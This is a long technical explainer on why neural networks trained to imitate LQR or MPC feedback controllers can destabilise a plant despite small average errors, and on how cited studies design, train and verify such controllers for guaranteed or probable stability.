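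A correction can destabilise a plant because it treats an unusual state the same way as a corrupted measurement. Consider the plant dx/dt = x + u with the reference controller u = −2x, which gives dx/dt = −x and is stable from every starting state. Suppose a network computes −2x exactly, but its training data cover only states between −1 and 1, and a run-time correction moves any input outside that range to the nearest point in it. At x = 3 the network receives 1 and outputs −2, so dx/dt = 1 and the state grows. The state diverges from every start above 2, although the uncorrected network would stabilise the plant from all of them.

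## Why a small average error does not make a learned controller stable

Each command from a learned controller affects the state it receives next. A test on recorded states leaves out this loop, because it measures how closely the network matches the reference controller in states that the network's commands did not produce.

### Three command errors on one plant

Take a plant with a single state, x′ = 1.2x + u, where x′ is the state one step later. Without control, the state grows by 20% per step. The reference command u = −0.7x, which is the LQR law for the running cost 0.56x² + u², gives x′ = 0.5x and halves the state at every step. A network that imitates this command adds an error, so the closed loop becomes

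x′ = 0.5x + e(x).

Suppose the error never exceeds 0.05 in magnitude. Then |x′| ≤ 0.5|x| + 0.05, so any excess of |x| over 0.1 at least halves at each step. The state therefore converges to the interval [−0.1, 0.1], however the error varies within its bound.

Now let e(x) = 0.6x near zero and cap it at ±0.05 once |x| exceeds 1/12. The error is still at most 0.05, but near zero the loop is x′ = 0.5x + 0.6x = 1.1x, so the origin is unstable. A state of 0.001 grows by 10% per step until it passes 1/12, then approaches 0.1, where 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1. With a cap of 0.001, the state would approach 0.002 instead, and the origin would still be unstable. If the error has slope s at zero, the loop near zero is x′ = (0.5 + s)x, so the state shrinks only if s is between −1.5 and 0.5.

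The table compares this error with two others.

| Command error e(x) | Average size for x between −1 and 1 | Largest size | Slope at zero | Where the state ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6x, capped at ±0.05 | 0.048 | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.1 or −0.1 |
| 0.05 everywhere | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 between 0.79 and 0.81, otherwise 0 | 0.004 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.8 from starts between 0.79 and 0.81, otherwise 0 |

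The constant error has no slope, so every trajectory still converges, though to the wrong point. The third error has by far the smallest average, and the controller has no error near the origin. But a plant that starts between 0.79 and 0.81 never leaves that interval, because there x′ = 0.5x + 0.4, which converges to 0.8. A bound on the largest error therefore guarantees convergence to a region around the goal, and a bound on the slope guarantees local stability, but a bound on the average error guarantees neither.

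Ordinary training usually minimises the squared command error over states from the reference controller's trajectories. Many of these states lie close to the goal, where a slope that destabilises the plant barely affects the loss. At x = 0.001, for example, an error of 0.6x is only 0.0006, and its square is less than a millionth.

### Accurate networks in simulation

Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, found such failures in a plant with 64 state variables and two control inputs. The plant approximates a Burgers-type equation, a simple model of flow along a line, which they modified to be unstable without control. They used training sets of 8 to 128 optimal trajectories from random starting points and trained ten networks of each type on each size of set. They then ran every controller from 100 starting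 points at the edge of the training region.

Standard networks needed high accuracy to be locally stable. Greater accuracy made stability more likely, but some very accurate networks still failed. One of them followed the optimal trajectory closely until about t = 15 and then became unstable. Accuracy was therefore not a good guide to whether a controller was stable, but among the controllers that did stabilise the plant, the more accurate ones came closer to the optimal cost.

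The same group saw similar behaviour in a simulated fixed-wing aircraft (Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang, 2022, *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control With Guaranteed Local Stability*). A network tracked the optimal flight closely, then suddenly destabilised the aircraft, which settled in an undesired steady state, much as the example plant can get stuck at 0.8.

Testing for the largest error instead of the average would help, but the largest error is hard to find. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues show that N independent random tests underestimate it by more than ε with probability Fᴺ, where F is the probability that a single test does. In the example, the faulty interval covers 1% of the range, so 100 random tests miss it with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With six state variables, a faulty region one tenth as wide as the range in each direction covers a millionth of the volume,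 so even a million random tests would also miss it with probability of about 37%. Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues therefore recommend searching for the largest error by optimisation.

In an earlier study, Izzo and colleagues trained 27 networks of different sizes on 11.8 million state–command pairs to bring a two-dimensional model of a quadcopter to hover. All 27 were locally stable. This better result may be partly because the quadcopter is easier to stabilize. Without feedback, a small tilt makes it drift away steadily, while deviations in the Burgers-type plant can grow exponentially.

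Stability margins did not improve with accuracy. The three networks with one hidden layer had average errors of about 0.03, compared with 0.006 to 0.011 for the deeper ones. Yet they stayed stable with delays of up to 0.13–0.14 seconds between measurement and command, while the deeper networks tolerated only 0.02–0.09 seconds. The time a small disturbance took to decay to a tenth of its size was also not clearly related to accuracy.

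### How errors compound

Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a controller on another controller's commands, call this problem compounding error. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (2026) traces the theory to Ross and Bagnell, who showed that the expected cost of imitation can grow with the square of the number of steps. If an imitator chooses a wrong action with probability p at each step, and one wrong action can spoil all later steps, the extra cost over H steps is at most about pH².

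This works for discrete actions such as chess moves. A network that outputs continuous commands almost never matches its reference exactly, so p is close to 1 however small the errors are. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can then grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the plant is stable both without control and under the reference controller.

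Their proof uses two plants that look the same in the training data. With one choice of their parameter, these are:

- plant A: x₁′ = 1.5x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ and x₂′ = −0.75x₁ + u₂;
- plant B: x₁′ = −0.875x₁ + 0.75x₂ + u₁ and x₂′ = u₂.

Each plant has its own reference controller, which brings the state to zero in one step. If all demonstrations start with x₁ = 0, both controllers command u₁ = −0.75x₂ and u₂ = 0, and the state goes to zero in both plants. A learner cannot tell from these data which plant produced them, or what the right response is when x₁ is not zero.

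Suppose the learner copies this command and adds some response ax₁ to u₁. Then x₁ is multiplied at every step by 1.5 + a in plant A and by −0.875 + a in plant B. No choice of a brings both factors below 1 in absolute value. The best compromise, a = −0.3125, gives both an absolute value of 1.1875, so an error of 0.001 in x₁ grows to 0.03 after 20 steps and to almost 1 after 40. Plant A is stable without control only because its two states are coupled, and copying the reference cancels part of that coupling.

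The full theorem adds a nonlinear part that the learner can't reproduce exactly, which causes the initial error. For smooth controllers, with or without state-independent noise, the execution error over H steps is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the best achievable error on the demonstrations, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, this factor is about 130. If the plant may be unstable without control, the factor becomes 2ᴴ and the result covers every method that learns only from demonstrations. This second result requires enough state variables, at least 37 for a horizon of 50 steps.

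Both results depend on the learner not knowing the plant. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner who knew it could avoid the problem by considering only controllers that stabilise it. A model of the plant is usually available when a network is trained to imitate MPC, so the theorems do not rule out success in that case. They show that low error on demonstrations is not enough by itself to guarantee success. Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated a stable plant and found that the execution error of ordinary imitation rose during training while its validation loss fell, and that random commands did better than all the learned controllers.

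Robot builders often use action chunking, in which the network outputs several commands at once and the robot carries them out before measuring again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) proves that sufficiently long chunks keep the trajectory error within a constant factor of the error on demonstrations, regardless of the horizon. Measuring less often can help because the learned feedback may itself cause instability.

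The proof requires a plant in which disturbances die out without feedback. In the example plant, x′ = 1.2x + u, a state error of 0.01 would more than quadruple during a chunk of eight steps.

Recent measurements suggest that imitation alone rarely produces stable feedback. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) tested controllers on three collections of simulated robot tasks. At one test setting, 3 to 88 of the tested moments per task counted as stable in closed loop, while hundreds did not.

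### A built-in linear-quadratic term

One remedy is to fix the controller's slope at the goal in advance. In their 2021 design, Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues add a network N to the LQR command. For the example plant, leaving out the function that enforces actuator limits, this gives

u = −0.7x + N(x) − N(0).

Subtracting N(0) makes the command zero at the origin, so the origin is an equilibrium. But the network still changes the slope: if N has slope 0.6 at zero, the loop is again x′ = 1.1x. The 2022 design by Nakamura-Zimmerer and colleagues also removes this slope:

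u = −0.7x + N(x) − N(0) − N′(0)x.

The loop near zero is now x′ = 0.5x, whatever the weights. With several state variables, N′(0) is the matrix of the network's derivatives at the goal. Their first proposition is that the goal is locally stable even if the network is poorly trained, because the linearised controller is exactly the LQR controller. They also prove that, on a bounded set, such networks can approximate as closely as desired any continuous feedback law that is smooth near the goal, so the built-in term does not limit what the network can represent.

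The guarantee may cover only a small region. Suppose a badly trained network outputs N(x) = −0.6x near zero, capped at ±0.05. Removing its slope adds 0.6x to the command everywhere, so for x above 1/12 the loop becomes x′ = 1.1x − 0.05, which has an equilibrium at x = 0.5. The state converges to zero if it starts with |x| < 0.5 and diverges if it starts with |x| > 0.5, even though the proposition holds.

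In simulation, the designs worked at states well outside the immediate neighbourhood of the goal. All the controllers with the 2021 design, even the very inaccurate ones, stabilised the Burgers-type plant from all 100 starts. In the later tests in *Neural Network Optimal Feedback Control with Guaranteed Local Stability*, the controllers with the new designs also did so, but only the most accurate standard networks did. These results make a large region of attraction plausible for this plant, but 100 sampled starts do not prove it.

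*Joint Learning of Control Lyapunov Functions and Controllers via Stable-by-Design Surrogates* (2026) uses the same principle. Its controller equals −Kx plus a correction that shrinks at least as fast as the square of the distance to the goal. If the gain K stabilises the linearised plant, the full loop is locally exponentially stable, meaning small deviations decay at least exponentially fast.

### Training on the states the controller visits

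A second remedy changes the training data. DAgger, short for data aggregation, is a method that Ross and colleagues introduced in 2011. As *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, the method repeats three steps:

1. Run the learned controller and record the states it reaches.
2. Obtain the reference command in each of these states.
3. Add the new pairs to the training data and retrain.

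If the reference is an MPC controller, a computer can carry out the second step without any human demonstrator.

In the example with the capped error, the plant comes to rest at x = 0.1, where the network outputs −0.02 instead of −0.07. DAgger repeatedly adds this state to the data. If retraining halves the cap, the plant comes to rest at 0.05, and the next round collects data there. The error shrinks at the states where the plant settles, but the slope at the origin can stay wrong through every round.

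*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) proves that the two kinds of training differ for a model of a plasma, a gas of charged particles. The demonstrations never excite one of the plasma's unstable wave patterns, so a controller trained only on them can have an arbitrarily small imitation error and still produce a slight bias in that pattern, which then grows exponentially. With DAgger-style training, the instability grows at most polynomially. This is much slower over long runs, but a bound that grows with time does not establish stability.

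DAgger has to run a controller that may still be bad. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to the reference controller's commands while collecting data. They record each command without the noise, so the network learns how the reference recovers from disturbances. In the example, noise of up to 0.1 keeps the state moving within about 0.2 of the origin instead of letting it shrink towards zero. At x = 0.2, an uncapped slope error of 0.6 would cause a command error of 0.12, which would clearly show up in the loss.

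They also keep some trajectories without noise, because in a nonlinear plant the noise shifts the average path, and training only on shifted paths leaves a permanent error. They prove that this mixture keeps errors from growing exponentially, even if the plant is unstable without control. The result requires a smooth plant and a reference controller that makes disturbances die out, but it doesn't require repeated rounds of data collection. In one simulated robot task, noise injection did about as well as more advanced iterative methods, and in another it was more reliable.

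Simchowitz and colleagues similarly find that, for ordinary imitation, the error bound grows only in proportion to the number of steps if the reference controller's trajectories are sufficiently spread out in all directions. A good reference controller may not produce that spread, because it drives all trajectories towards the same goal.

### Training on the cost of whole trajectories

Kunisch and Walter (2021) train the network without imitation in *Semiglobal Optimal Feedback Stabilization of Autonomous Systems via Deep Neural Network Approximation*, a third approach. They let the network control a model of the plant from many starting states, and they choose the weights that minimise the average cost of the resulting trajectories. The loss therefore includes the effect of each command on all later states.

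The example shows why the length of the trajectories matters. From x = 1, the reference controller's total cost is 1.40. Under the network with the capped error, the state never falls below 0.1, and the error of 0.05 adds 0.006 to the cost at every step. The network's total cost is 1.51 after 20 steps, only 8% above the optimum, but it reaches 7.4 after 1,000 steps and grows without bound over an infinite horizon. If the total cost from some start is finite over an infinite horizon, the state must converge to zero from that start, but a computer can simulate only a finite part of that horizon.

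Kunisch and Walter prove that optimal stabilising networks exist and that their controls converge to the optimal feedback as the networks become more expressive. This justifies the method, but it does not apply to any particular trained network. Training may end at weights far from the best ones, and the starting states used in training may miss a region where the controller fails.

A recent result separates the possible causes of such a shortfall. Song, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Error Estimates and Convergence Analysis for Learning Mechanism–AI Coupled Dynamical Systems*, study models that combine known equations with a learned term, such as a model of an epidemic with an unknown transmission rate. They treat the learned term as a control u(t) that minimises a cost over a fixed time T. The cost of the trained network exceeds the optimum by at most the sum of four errors:

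- the approximation error, because a network of limited size may be unable to represent the best control. For their piecewise linear construction, this error is at most proportional to 1/N, where N is the number of time intervals;
- the numerical error, because a computer solves the differential equation in steps. For the simple Euler method, it is at most proportional to the step size;
- the generalisation error, because training uses a limited number of observations. The bound on this term holds with a chosen probability;
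- the optimisation error, which is the gap between the trained network's loss and the lowest loss that any allowed weights could reach.

Larger networks, smaller steps and more observations reduce the first three. The fourth is generally unknown, because training can stop at weights that look optimal locally but are not the best overall. Song and colleagues therefore leave it in the bound as a separate quantity. Their experiments also show that two models with similar training losses can produce trajectories of different accuracy if one uses a coarser numerical solver.

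Even if all four errors were known, their sum would bound the cost only up to time T. In the example, a controller with an excess cost of 0.11 after 20 steps never reaches the goal. The main theorem is also an open-loop result, because its control depends only on time.

For feedback laws, Song and colleagues give a conditional estimate. If two laws differ by at most ε everywhere, the states they produce differ by at most

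ε · b(eᶜᵀ − 1)/c, with c = a + bL,

where a and b bound how strongly the plant responds to changes in state and command, and L bounds the slope of the feedback law. For the plant dx/dt = x + u with u = −2x, a and b are 1 and L is 2, so c = 3. At T = 1 the bound is 6.4ε, but at T = 10 it is about 3.6 trillion times ε. The true difference never exceeds ε, because the closed loop is dx/dt = −x and continually reduces it. The estimate uses only the size of the feedback's slope and ignores its sign, so it counts the stabilising feedback as another source of growth. A useful bound over long times has to take into account that the reference controller pulls the state back.

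## From a bound on the controller's error to a proof of stability

At every step of the closed loop, the reference command moves the state towards the goal, and the error in the learned controller's command pushes it off course. Proving stability requires comparing these two effects on a common scale. When the reference is an MPC controller, the cost of its plans provides that scale.

### The optimal cost as a Lyapunov function

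Let V(x) be the cost of the best plan that MPC can make from state x, and suppose each plan has five commands. MPC applies the first command, and if the model is exact, the plant reaches the predicted state. The other four commands can then start a new plan. A standard design takes the fifth command from a simple law, usually linear, that works in a small terminal set around the goal. It also makes the terminal cost large enough that it falls by at least the running cost of this extra step. This new plan therefore costs at most V(x) minus the running cost of the step just taken. The best plan from the new state costs no more than this one, so V falls by at least the running cost at every step.

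Li and You (2026), in *ReLU Networks for Model Predictive Control*, express this for a linear plant x′ = Ax + Bu with three positive constants:

- c₁‖x‖² ≤ V(x) ≤ c₂‖x‖²;
- V(x′) ≤ V(x) − c₃‖x‖² when MPC chooses u.

The inequalities hold in a region {V ≤ γ} around the goal, and MPC can find a plan from every state in it. Since ‖x‖² is at least V/c₂, the second inequality gives V(x′) ≤ (1 − c₃/c₂)V(x). In the paper's main example, c₂ is 15.8 and c₃ is 1, so V falls by at least 6% per step.

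Now let a network choose the command, with a command error of at most d. The next state then differs from the one under MPC by at most ‖B‖d. If V changes by at most L per unit of distance anywhere in the region, the error adds at most L‖B‖d to the next value of V:

V(x′) ≤ (1 − c₃/c₂)V(x) + L‖B‖d.

The decrease is proportional to V, while the added term is constant. They balance at

V* = L‖B‖d·c₂/c₃.

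When V is above V*, it decreases towards V*. When V is at or below V*, it cannot rise above V*, because the right-hand side is then at most V*. So if V* is smaller than γ, the set {V ≤ V*} is invariant and every trajectory that starts in the region converges to that set. Since V is at least c₁‖x‖², every point in the set is within √(V*/c₁) of the goal. This distance is proportional to the square root of d, the estimate that follows from the earlier analysis in *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers* (Fabiani and Goulart, 2021).

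### Why the set should shrink in proportion to the error

Near the goal no limit is active, and MPC's command is a linear function of the state. So multiplying the state and the errors by ten multiplies the whole trajectory by ten, and an error 100 times smaller should give a set 100 times smaller. The scalar plant in the previous section scaled this way, since its final interval was always twice the error bound. The square-root formula, however, gives a set only ten times smaller.

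The formula is imprecise because it uses L, the steepest slope of V anywhere in the region, at every point. V behaves like a squared distance, which is almost flat near the goal. For V = x², the slope is 6 at x = 3 but 0.02 at x = 0.01, so using 6 everywhere overstates the effect of an error at x = 0.01 by a factor of 300.

Li and You replace L with a slope that depends on the state:

|V(x₁) − V(x₂)| ≤ c₀ · max(‖x₁‖, ‖x₂‖) · ‖x₁ − x₂‖.

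The proof uses the form of V, which is a sum of squared predicted states and commands. For a linear plant with linear limits, each predicted state or command is a piecewise linear function of x that is zero at the goal, so its size is at most a constant times ‖x‖. If a and b are the values of one of these functions at x₁ and x₂, then a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). The size of a − b is at most a constant times the distance between x₁ and x₂, and the size of a + b is at most a constant times the larger of their norms.

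With this slope, the inequality for the network becomes

V(x′) ≤ V(x) − c₃‖x‖² + c₄‖x‖d + c₅d².

If r = ‖x‖/d, the change in V is at most d²(−c₃r² + c₄r + c₅), which is negative once r exceeds a value that depends only on c₃, c₄ and c₅. V therefore falls whenever the state is further from the goal than a fixed multiple of d. Li and You use this to prove that the state converges exponentially to the set {V ≤ c₆d²}, whose size is proportional to d.

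With the constants from their example and a command error of 0.001, the square-root formula bounds the state's distance from the goal by 2.1, and the new formula bounds it by 0.85. For an error of 0.00001, the bounds are 0.21 and 0.0085. But c₆ is large, about 765,000, so the square-root formula gives the smaller bound for errors above about 0.006. The largest error their theorem allows in this example is 0.0078, so the new bound is smaller over most of the allowed range but not at its upper end.

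### Keeping commands and states within their limits

The region {V ≤ γ} contains only states that respect the plant's limits, and the argument above shows that the state never leaves it. That argument does not cover the limits on commands. MPC often commands the actuator at its limit, as it does in 72% of the region in Li and You's example. A network imitating those commands will sometimes exceed the limit, for example by outputting 1.001 when the limit is 1.

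Li and You solve this by training the network on clipped MPC commands, without changing the MPC controller itself. If commands must lie between −1 and 1, they clip MPC's commands to the range from −(1 − ε) to 1 − ε. A network that stays within ε of the clipped commands cannot exceed the real limit. Its command differs from MPC's original command by at most 2ε, with up to ε from the clipping and up to ε from the imperfect fit. With several actuators, the bound on the clipping error grows by a factor that depends on the shape of the allowed set.

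Another option is to clip the network's output to the input limits at run time. As Fabiani and Goulart point out, this never increases the bound on the command error, because MPC's command already lies within those limits. When each actuator has its own separate limits, clipping takes almost no computation.

For nonlinear plants, designers often tighten the limits inside the planning problem, so that a plan remains usable after the plant has drifted away from it. Yu, Sun and colleagues do this in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. Suppose one step multiplies an existing state deviation by at most v₁, and a command error of at most ē adds at most v₂ē. After i steps the deviation is at most

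v₂ē(1 + v₁ + v₁² + … + v₁ⁱ⁻¹).

The example is an unstable nonlinear plant with two state variables and plans of five steps. With v₁ = 1.201, v₂ = 0.268 and ē = 0.00026, the deviation is at most 0.00007 after one step and 0.00052 after five. The tightened planning problem therefore barely differs from the original. The command limit falls from 2 to 1.9997, and only 95 points on a grid of states with spacing 0.01 no longer have a valid plan.

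This formula becomes useless over long horizons. After 50 steps, the same numbers give a deviation of 3.3, which exceeds the state limit of 2, so no tightened limit would be strict enough.

Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues had already avoided this growth in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* (2018). They assume that some feedback law makes neighbouring trajectories approach each other, and they tighten the limits as if this law were correcting the deviation along the plan. Each step then tightens the limits by less than the one before, and the total tightening stays bounded. In their example, a chemical reactor with a horizon of 180 steps, the state limits become about 27% stricter by the end of the plan, and would never become more than about 50% stricter, however long the horizon.

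This design tolerates command errors of up to 0.0051. Hertneck and colleagues calculate that an older method, which bounded the growth by Lipschitz constants alone, would have tolerated errors of at most 10⁻⁴¹, which no practical network could achieve.

### A theorem for a huge network and a check of a small one

Li and You also derive how large a network has to be for a sufficiently accurate one to exist. Their result covers ReLU networks, whose neurons output max(0, z) for a weighted input z. They apply it to a plant whose state is its position and velocity and whose command is an acceleration between −1 and 1.

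A network with 2,223 layers of 666,000 neurons each, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ parameters, is large enough to meet the largest allowed error of 0.0078. The required size grows quickly as the allowed error shrinks or the number of state variables increases. At a fixed width, halving the error roughly doubles the depth for two state variables and multiplies it by 64 for twelve.

They then trained a network with 177 parameters to match MPC's command clipped with ε = 0.00089. The loss was a smooth approximation of the largest error instead of the usual average. By solving mixed-integer programs, an exact type of optimisation, they showed that the network's output never differs from this target by more than 1.43 × 10⁻⁵ anywhere in the region and never exceeds 0.9991.

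With clipping included, the command differs from MPC's by at most 0.000905. The state therefore converges to the set {V ≤ 0.63}, which covers 1% of the region's area. The square-root formula would give {V ≤ 4.37}. In 60 simulations that started near the region's edge, the state entered the smaller set within nine steps and then continued to the goal. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the state reaches the goal, because it allows the maximum error at every state.

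Clipping accounts for about 98% of the total error bound of 0.000905. If a retrained network fitted its target equally well with ε reduced to 1.43 × 10⁻⁵, the bound and the width of the guaranteed set would both be about 32 times smaller.

The proof for the small network uses only the measured maximum error and the Lyapunov inequality, so it doesn't depend on the theorem about how large a network has to be.

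### Why existence does not mean that training succeeds

Training can fail to find weights that fit the target even when such weights exist. For example, a one-neuron network that computes max(0, wx) fits the target x exactly for x between 0 and 1 when w = 1. But if training starts at w = −1, the output is zero for every example and stays zero under small changes in w. The gradient is therefore zero, so gradient descent never changes w.

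Larger networks rarely fail this completely, but training can still stop at weights that are only locally optimal. Hertneck and colleagues also note that the required number of neurons is usually unknown. Li and You treat the problem of training a network to meet their condition as a general challenge in machine learning, outside the scope of their work.

In *Data-driven learning of feedback maps for explicit robust predictive control*, Ganguly, Gupta and Chatterjee (2025) wanted a network to stay within 0.1 of a robust MPC controller for a plant with two state variables. At a width of 64 neurons, the theory required a depth of 8,721,411, but a network with a depth of 4 met the tolerance in tests.

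The network's mean squared error was about 10⁻⁵, or a typical error of 0.003. Its largest error was 0.09, about 30 times as much. Across six networks of slightly different sizes, the mean squared error varied by a factor of 90, while the largest error stayed between 0.09 and 0.10. Lowering the mean squared error therefore barely reduced the largest error, which the stability proof depends on. Ganguly and colleagues conclude that it is difficult in practice to ensure that training reliably reaches a given maximum error.

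Their other method needs no training. It computes MPC's commands on a grid of states and blends them with a fixed formula, and theory gives the grid spacing that keeps the error below a chosen value everywhere. Keeping it below 0.03 took 22,801 grid points. The number of points grows so quickly with the number of state variables that the method works for at most about five.

### Allowing larger errors far from the goal

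A fixed error bound is stricter than necessary far from the goal, where the plant can tolerate larger errors. Suppose instead that the command error is at most c₈‖x‖. The terms that weaken the decrease of V are then proportional to ‖x‖², like the decrease itself. If c₈ is small enough, V falls by a fixed fraction at every step, and the state converges to the goal instead of a set around it.

A network whose error vanishes exactly at the goal is hard to train, so Li and You allow a small constant error near the goal. Farther away, the allowed error grows in proportion to ‖x‖ until it reaches a fixed maximum. To meet this bound, they multiply the network's output by a factor that is small near the goal, which shrinks the network's error there. They also stretch the network's input near the goal so that the function it has to learn does not become too steep.

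Two tests compared such a "scaled" network with an ordinary one on a chain of masses and springs with 12 state variables and three actuators. Each network had 77,187 parameters. The aim was to bring the state within 0.1 of the goal in one test and within 0.001 in the other.

| 12-state system | Ordinary, target 0.1 | Scaled, target 0.1 | Ordinary, target 0.001 | Scaled, target 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
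| Test states that met the error bound (%) | 99.9 | 99.9 | 0.02 | 99.4 |
| Largest error in the tests | 0.011 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.18 |
| Final distance from the goal | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 8.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ |

Scaling helped near the goal. When the plant started there, the ordinary networks accumulated several hundred times MPC's cost over 1,000 steps, because the plant came to rest slightly off target. The scaled networks' cost stayed within 4% of MPC's.

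However, none of the four networks has a stability proof. The theorem requires the error bound to hold at every state in the region, and even the best networks violated it at about 0.1% of the 300,000 test states. The scaled networks' largest errors, 0.09 and 0.18, are well above the allowed maximum of 0.051. Li and You also had to estimate several constants in the bound from sampled states, because describing MPC's commands exactly is impractical for this plant. Still, all 40 simulated runs of each network stayed in the region.

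### Finding the largest error by optimisation

Fabiani and Goulart showed how to compute a ReLU network's largest command error exactly. Each neuron is either off, with output zero, or on, with output equal to its weighted input. As long as the same neurons are on, the network is a linear function of the state. Similarly, the MPC command for a linear plant is a linear function of the state as long as the same limits are active.

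A mixed-integer program represents each of these choices by a variable that is 0 or 1, and a solver searches all states and choices for the largest difference between the two commands. A network with 40 hidden neurons has up to 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, on–off patterns, but the solver can rule out large groups of them at once. It also returns the state with the largest error, which is a useful example to add to the training data.

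Fabiani and Goulart use this method to compute the largest error and the error's steepest slope near the goal. As in the scalar plant, the state gets close to the goal if the largest error is small enough, and then converges to the goal if the slope is also small enough.

The tests covered six arrangements of masses and springs, with four to eight state variables and networks of 41 to 73 neurons. All six networks met the condition on the largest error, and four met the condition on the slope. The other two performed almost the same as MPC in simulation, so failing that condition does not show that a controller is unstable. Computing the largest error took between 13 seconds and 35 minutes, and the time depended much more on the number of actuators than on the number of state variables.

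The optimisation gives an exact result, but the threshold it is compared with is less certain, because Fabiani and Goulart estimated some of the quantities in the threshold numerically, including the slope of V. A strict proof would need guaranteed bounds on those quantities as well.

*Stability Verification of Neural Network Controllers using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2022) applies the same kind of check to a robust MPC controller, whose design includes a margin for disturbances. If the largest command error is within the margin, the state reaches an invariant set around the goal. The controller then switches from the network to a linear law that brings the state to the goal, so the network's slope at the goal doesn't matter.

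Mixed-integer programs depend on the on–off structure of ReLU neurons. Drummond, Duncan and colleagues (2022), in *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks*, cover smoother neurons by replacing each neuron's exact response with quadratic inequalities that it always satisfies. They describe MPC's solution in a similar way, then use convex optimisation to find numbers a and b such that

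‖e(x)‖² ≤ a‖x‖² + b

for every state in a given box. If b is zero, the error shrinks in proportion to the distance from the goal, and a sufficiently small a then implies convergence to the goal itself. The bound can be much larger than the true error, because the inequalities also allow responses that no real neuron produces. The method covers linear plants with limits on the command but not on the state.

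### Lipschitz constants and dense data

For nonlinear plants, MPC's command usually has no piecewise linear form that an exact solver could use. Alsmeier, Theiner and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning of MPC with Neural Networks*, instead bound the error between training examples. Suppose every state has a training example within distance s, and the network's error at the examples is at most e₀. Moving from an example to a nearby state changes MPC's command by at most L₁s and the network's by at most L₂s, where L₁ and L₂ are their Lipschitz constants, or steepest slopes. The error is therefore at most

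e₀ + (L₁ + L₂)s

at every state. With L₁ = 2, L₂ = 3 and e₀ = 0.01, for example, a tolerance of 0.06 requires s = 0.01.

The amount of data this method needs limits its use. Halving s multiplies the number of examples needed by 4 with two state variables and by 4,096 with twelve. Alsmeier and colleagues reduce the data needed by training the network to match the slope of MPC's command as well as its value. On a simulated pendulum, this lowered the network's Lipschitz constant from 384 to 208 and the largest error on the training data from 3.2 to 1.8.

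Those values are still far too high for a useful bound. Even if MPC's own slope were zero, a tolerance of 2 would require a square grid of about 17 million examples, and the networks were trained on only 350. Both networks swung the pendulum upright, but one broke the state limits during 47% of the run and the other during 40%. The experiment therefore supports the training method but not the guarantee, which would also require a robust MPC controller as the reference.

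Alsmeier and colleagues' theorem still requires a check of the trained network, although they present it as a replacement for such checks. Its condition depends on L₂ and e₀, which are known only once training has finished and which change when the network is trained on denser data. The theorem also assumes that MPC's command has a finite slope. A nonlinear MPC controller may violate this by steering left around an obstacle from one state and right from the state next to it.

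### Testing whole trajectories

Hertneck and colleagues introduced a method that works for any network and any plant that a computer can simulate. It has four steps:

1. Choose a tolerance for the command error and design a robust MPC controller that can withstand it.
2. Train a network on that controller's commands.
3. Simulate the network from randomly drawn starting states. A trajectory passes if the command error stays within the tolerance at every step until the state reaches the terminal set, where a linear law takes over.
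4. Use the share of passes to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a new trajectory passes. If the bound is too low, test more trajectories or retrain.

Each trajectory has to count as one test, because the states along it are not independent. For the fourth step, Hertneck and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality. With confidence 1 − β, the true probability is at least the measured share minus √(ln(2/β)/(2N)), where N is the number of trajectories.

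In the reactor example, 99.87% of 34,980 trajectories passed. At 99% confidence the margin is 0.87 percentage points, so at least 99% of random starts pass. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on a four-core computer, but the finished network computed a command over 200 times faster than MPC.

Hoeffding's inequality doesn't depend on the number of state variables, which is its main advantage over grids and exact optimisation. Ganguly and colleagues therefore used it to check their networks. In their two-state example, 98.95% of 50,000 trajectories passed, which was enough to guarantee with 99% confidence that at least 98% of trajectories would pass.

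Yu and colleagues refine the scheme in *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees*. They choose a tolerance small enough that MPC's cost still decreases at every step, despite the errors, until the state reaches the terminal set. In their example, the cost falls by at least 0.078 per step outside that set, and a tolerance of 0.00026 keeps the effect of the errors below this amount. Although the plant has only two state variables, the dataset contained 6 million states with their MPC plans, 97% of them for training.

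To verify the network, they drew 100,000 new starting states and found that 90.951% of the trajectories passed. They then applied the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose margin depends on the measured variance σ² of the pass–fail results:

margin = √(2σ² ln(2/β)/N) + 7 ln(2/β)/(3(N − 1)).

If nearly all trajectories pass, or nearly all fail, the variance is small and so is the margin. Here σ² was 0.0823 and β was 10⁻⁵, which gives a margin of 0.477 percentage points. With 99.999% confidence, a random trajectory passes with probability at least 90.474%. Hoeffding's inequality would have given 90.170%. The gain is larger for small samples. With 1,000 trajectories, the bound is 84.2%, compared with 83.6% from Hoeffding's inequality.

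The original scheme by Hertneck and colleagues enlarges the sample and repeats the test until the network passes or the sample reaches a maximum size, which gives a poor network several chances to pass by luck. Yu and colleagues correct this by requiring a final test on a fresh set of starting states.

The controller did better than the guaranteed 90% in 500,000 further simulations, where every trajectory converged and none broke a limit. The command error exceeded the tolerance in about 9% of the verification runs, but this does not by itself cause a failure, because the theory assumes that every error has the worst possible effect.

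These 500,000 runs support a stronger statement than the tolerance test does. With no failures, the formula ln(1/β)/N bounds the probability of failure at 0.0023% for the same confidence. If a run reaches the terminal set within all limits, no further argument about command error is needed, because the linear law is provably stable there.

### A probability over starts and a proof for every start

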